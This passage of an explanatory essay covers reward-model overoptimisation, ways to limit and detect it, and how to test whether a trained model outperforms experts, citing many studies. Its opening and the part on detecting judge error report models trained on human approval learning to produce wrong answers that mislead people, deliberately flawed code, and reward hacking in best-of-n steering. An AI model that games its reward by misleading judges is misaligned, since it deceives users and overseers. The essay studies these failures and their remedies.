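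They repeated the training with the general scoring model, after restoring the passages and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the scoring model's rewards rose with it. When they kept the new language model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the rewards rose. So restoring the passages explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the new language model may explain why accuracy stopped falling as the rewards rose.

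Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but dispute whether this experiment shows it happening under normal conditions. Wen told them that the limited information was part of the design.

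I think the original study still shows that people can approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a poor proxy for their approval. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. It is also weak evidence about experts with enough time, because nobody can carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to correct learner error is to get new judgments on the artefacts that the search finds. Suppose the copywriter rates the two slogans that the first learner ranks highest. The learner predicted 7.4 and 6.8, but she gives them 6 and 8. The second slogan is the first with "you" added, so the learner can use her ratings to correct the weight on "you" to 1. It then picks the best slogan.

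*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this, again with a larger model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the gains slowed after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. Training each new scoring model on the judgments from every round worked best, although training then costs more each round. The experts' time would probably cost more than the training. Fresh judgments also do not correct the judge's own errors.

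Another option is to use several scoring models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that averaging their scores isn't cautious. Suppose three models give one slogan 12, 5 and 4, and another 6.5, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average because of one model that is probably wrong. Using the lowest score favours the second slogan, and so does subtracting a large enough penalty for disagreement from the average. The lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the artefact. But if every model learned from a record in which all the rhyming slogans were long, they may all make the same mistake. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that using several models takes extra memory and computation, and proposes a way to estimate a single model's uncertainty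 that needs less of both.

A search can also apply a **penalty for unfamiliar artefacts**. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model on typical answers and uses it to lower the scores of unusual ones. As $n$ grew, plain best of $n$ improved and then got worse, while the penalised version kept improving. However, too large a penalty rules out good artefacts because they are new. If the copywriter would like a short rhyming slogan best but had never rated one, a strong penalty would rule it out.

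A related penalty discourages a generator from moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty raised the scoring model's score at a given distance but not the true score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

**Stopping early** takes no extra computation, but it requires knowing when to stop. If true quality rises to a single peak and then falls, the number of drafts can be increased until measured quality stops improving, which requires a sample of drafts with known quality. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to set a limit on $n$ and the other half to check it, and warn against assuming that a curve will keep rising beyond the largest number tested. A softer method picks at random among the high-scoring drafts, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time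 Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this helped only modestly in a robot-control experiment with 75 candidate actions, and that no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

Only **mixing in outcomes** deals with judge error. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Outcomes can be slow to arrive, and they can mislead, as with the patients whom doctors treated early. A company might therefore use the copywriter's ratings to narrow a million slogans to ten, then run those ten as advertisements and see which sells most. If the slogans she rates highest sell no better than the rest, her taste is a poor guide to sales.

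A more careful judgment can sometimes replace an outcome. The correct answers in Wen's question task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Giving experts more time, or the notes behind a letter, could therefore reduce judge error where no outcome is available, but it won't remove mistakes they would still make after careful thought.

### Signs that a search has gone too far

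A search may have gone too far if predicted ratings keep rising while fresh judges' ratings stay flat or fall. Detecting this requires saving winners from several stages of the search and having people rate them together without knowing which stage each came from. A gap between predicted and actual ratings is less worrying by itself. The first learner overestimated its slogan by 1.4 points and still beat the copywriter's own plan.

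A cheaper check is to score the results with models that played no part in the search. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for image generation, using separate scores for training and testing. If only the training score improves, the search has probably exploited an error. If both improve, the two models could still share an error, so the check can't fully replace human judges.

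Gui and colleagues suggest checking the drafts in the top 1% of scores. If those drafts are worse than average, a larger search will do more harm. This check needs many drafts of known quality, because only one in a hundred falls in that group.

People can also check whether the winners all share an odd feature, such as great length, that the scoring model may be overvaluing. But penalising that feature doesn't always fix the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length didn't remove overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

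None of these checks reliably detects judge error. The main sign of it is that approval rises while outcomes don't improve, or that quick and careful judgments increasingly disagree. Developers who read a few examples may be convinced by the same wrong answers that convinced the judge. Automatic detection is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

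## Testing whether the learner has outperformed the experts

Suppose a hospital has trained a learner on its doctors' diagnoses and wants to know whether the learner now does better than they do. It could test this as follows:

1. **Choose the standard first.** Decide whether the learner has to beat the average doctor, the doctors' pooled answer, the best doctor, or the best doctor on each case. Write this down, along with the measure of error and the number of cases, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever comparison the learner happens to win.
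2. **Get the truth from somewhere else.** Use a biopsy, or what later happened to the patient, instead of the same doctors' diagnoses.
3. **Match the conditions.** Give both sides the same cases and the same definition of a correct answer. Give the doctors enough time and pay to do their best. If they normally examine the patient, test them with the patient and again with only the file. The second test compares them with the learner at reading files, and the first compares them at the actual job.
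4. **Blind the judges.** If people have to mark the answers, don't tell them which side each came from, and remove obvious giveaways such as length and layout.
5. **Include cases from outside the training record.** Use later patients and another hospital's patients, because the learner may have memorised old cases or relied on a clue that exists only in this hospital's files.
6. **Report every doctor's result.** Identify the best doctor on half of the cases and use the other half for the comparison. If ten doctors each have an 80% chance of getting any case right, the top scorer on 50 cases will average about 88% through luck alone.

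If the hospital claims that the learner produces better work, such as clearer letters, the learner and the experts both have to write new letters to the same brief. Otherwise the baseline may be as weak as the Reddit summaries were.

Extra comparisons can help explain why the learner won, which the test alone doesn't show. If averaging each doctor's repeated answers to the same case closes the gap, the learner won because its answers were less noisy. If letting the doctors search the literature closes it, the learner probably won because it had read more widely. And if a model built from the doctors' written rules does as well as the learner, their tacit knowledge isn't needed to explain the result.

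### When the labels come from people

Many benchmarks skip the second step and treat human labels as correct. Suppose labellers get 50 of 1,000 photographs wrong. A learner that identifies every photograph correctly will score 95%, while one that reproduces every label, mistakes included, will score 100%.

The same thing happens with squared error. Let $e_h$ be the labeller's error on a question and $e_L$ the learner's. The benchmark measures the distance between their two answers:

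$$E[(e_L-e_h)^2] = E[e_L^2] + E[e_h^2] - 2E[e_L e_h].$$

The first term on the right is the learner's real error. The last term lowers the measured error if the learner tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller. The labeller's own answers have a measured error of 0, however wrong they are, so no learner can beat her on this benchmark. Cunningham concludes that on many benchmarks we wouldn't know if computers had outperformed us.

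Learners often beat the published "human baseline" on benchmarks that use experts' labels as the correct answers. They can do this because the people who took the test were not the people who supplied the labels. A learner can beat one test-taker by giving more consistent answers, or beat amateurs by learning from experts' labels.

The human baseline may also be poor. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. Leading systems beat the human baseline on six of them. But on almost every task, the systems answered the full test set while people answered only a sample, as small as 3% for one task. The people who set the baseline on another task earned an average of \$3.60 an hour.

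Some of the labels were wrong too. One passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it was labeled "yes." A careful reader loses a point here, but a system trained on similar labels might not. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying people properly and publishing each person's answers, so that others can calculate how well the best person did.

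Testers can sometimes establish the right answer without relying on labels. To test whether a learner recognises dogs better than people do, Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of dogs or blurring existing ones. The tester then knows the picture contains a dog even if nobody looking at it can see one.

### When human judgment is the truth

No test can show that a learner has outperformed people at judging what a sentence means, because people's understanding determines the right answer. Cunningham says content moderation is similar, because a company usually defines the right decision as the majority vote of its paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee.

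This limit applies only to judging. A learner can't know better than people whether they like a slogan, but a panel of fresh judges can confirm that it has produced one they like more than a copywriter's.

The test also has to specify whose judgment counts. Declerck and colleagues object to giving each question a single correct answer when people disagree for good reasons, such as an ambiguous sentence or different backgrounds. They suggest scoring a system against different groups of people. A learner might then agree with the members of one group more often than they agree with each other, but score badly against another group.

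### Answering questions about a skill

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) are about troubleshooting laboratory work and require practical knowledge that specialists usually pick up through experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading language models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

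Such a lead is harder to interpret because experts wrote and reviewed the virology questions. A high score shows that a model agrees with the reviewed answers, but not that it knows something the reviewers don't. A lead over the average specialist would meet the weakest of the four standards.

Scores may also come from different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that have images, and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. For a related test on human pathogens, the human score comes from questions matched to each expert, not the full set.

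Broader reading probably explains more of the models' success than tacit knowledge does. A specialist knows a few techniques well, while a model has learned from written advice on nearly all of them. Written questions also leave out part of the specialist's job, because whoever wrote them had already picked out and described the relevant details, which a specialist at the bench has to notice herself.

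### Helping somebody carry out the skill

Hong and colleagues tested whether models could help beginners do practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks without human guidance. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use leading models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

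The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, was whether a person completed three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without them. The models gave no significant benefit on this measure.

This is weak evidence that the models were useless. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with access also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Newer models, or beginners with more practice at using them, might do better.

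A model can answer questions about a skill without enabling a beginner to carry it out. Experts write benchmark questions and include the right terms and relevant details. A beginner has to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. The one-page instruction on sexing chicks had a similar limit.

Tacit knowledge may account for part of the difference between the benchmark results and the trial results. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But one task that was expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge turned out to be easier, and 55% of the people without models completed it. On another task, the models often gave incorrect technical details, which is a failure of explicit knowledge.

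The trial compared beginners with and without help but had no group of experts doing the same tasks, so it can't show whether the models met any of the four standards.

### An assistant for customer support

Advice is easier to use when the job is writing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an assistant that had learned from customer-support conversations and suggested replies to workers. It helped novices far more than it helped the best workers.

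We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on what the best workers already did, since novices had much to learn from those workers' replies and the workers themselves had little. Cunningham makes the related prediction that people early in their careers will make more use of models that share existing knowledge.

Like the laboratory trial, this study compared workers with and without help, so it can't show that the assistant working alone would have outperformed the average worker, let alone the best one. If the best workers gained little, the assistant may have been about as good as they were, or worse but still good enough to help a novice.

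The best explanation is that the assistant passed on skilled workers' knowledge, some of which may have been tacit. To find out how much, the company could give some novices a written guide based on interviews with the best workers. If those novices improved as much as those using the assistant, the useful knowledge was explicit. Cho and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of maths tutors.

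### Predicting the results of research

Unpublished experiments are a good source of ground truth that doesn't depend on labels. Experts can predict the results, and the experiments then show whether they were right.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested language models and neuroscience experts on recently published abstracts. Neuroscientists altered the findings in 200 abstracts but left the background and methods alone, and test-takers had to pick the real version from each pair. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 experts and 50% for guessing. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the item, human accuracy rose to 66.2%.

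The models clearly beat the average expert, but it is less clear whether they would beat the experts' pooled answer. If the experts' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 82% of the time, as often as the models. Experts probably share many mistakes, so a real vote would do worse. The experts who rated themselves highest scored 66.2%, but this doesn't show that the models beat the best expert, because the people who rate themselves highest aren't always the most accurate.

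The experts were unpaid and had to choose an answer, whereas the researchers calculated which version of the abstract each model assigned a higher probability. The models might therefore have recognised altered text instead of predicting results. But they did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were mostly using the rest of the abstract. Memorisation also seems unlikely, because the models did no better on papers from early in the year, and a small model trained only on earlier literature also beat the experts.

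Broader reading is a better explanation here than lower noise or tacit knowledge copied from experts. An item's difficulty for a model had an average correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for people, compared with 0.75 between models. If the models were copying the experts with less noise, they should have found the same items difficult. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on this test, so models can pick up the patterns in the literature without reading it in anything like the way a scientist does.

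### Was it better than the best expert?

A smaller study shows why it is hard to compare a learner with the best expert. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. (This is a different paper from the one about misleading answers.) The model trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and could search earlier papers. They compared it with people on 45 pairs across five topics, with five researchers recruited for each topic.

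| | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the researchers' pooled answer, but it beat the best researchers by only two pairs. Wen and colleagues also chose the best researchers by their scores on these same pairs, which favours the researchers. If five people answered nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would average 69%. So the researchers' 60% isn't evidence that even the best had any skill at this task, and a fair test of the strong standard would need many more pairs.

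The system's advantage came mainly from training on outcomes. Without that training, leading models at the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search the same papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similar training raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 77%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to give a usable answer.

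Two studies compare GPT-4 with groups of human forecasters at predicting the results of social science experiments. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate people's responses in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. In their working paper, they describe this accuracy as equal to or better than that of human forecasters, but in a later version they claim only similar accuracy.

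Measured by correlation, GPT-4 roughly matched the experts' pooled answer, which is harder to match than the average expert's. But correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size, and language models tend to overestimate effects in social science, so they might have larger squared errors than the same forecasters. The most likely reason for their success is again that they learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people.

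Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models on changes to machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted in 82% of cases whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. If a model with that accuracy picked the most promising of many ideas, it would get about 70% of the gain from the best one, assuming that predictions and results follow bell curves. No human experts took the test, so it doesn't show whether the models outperform them.

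### Knowing which predictions to trust

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. A separate group of experts answered about 20% of them correctly, and 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Some models therefore beat the average expert, but by no more than about six percentage points.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they thought hardest to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought easiest. The models scored about 20% on both kinds. A laboratory that can act on only a few predictions would therefore do better to ask the experts, even though the best model has a higher overall score. A fair test should report each side's accuracy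 when it is confident as well as its average accuracy.

The experts' advantage may depend partly on how Sehwag and colleagues measured the models' confidence, which was by asking the models to state it. In the neuroscience study, Luo and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the probabilities that each model gave to the two abstracts, and found that the models were more accurate when they were more confident. The two studies used different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable. But a model's internal probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence leaves out.
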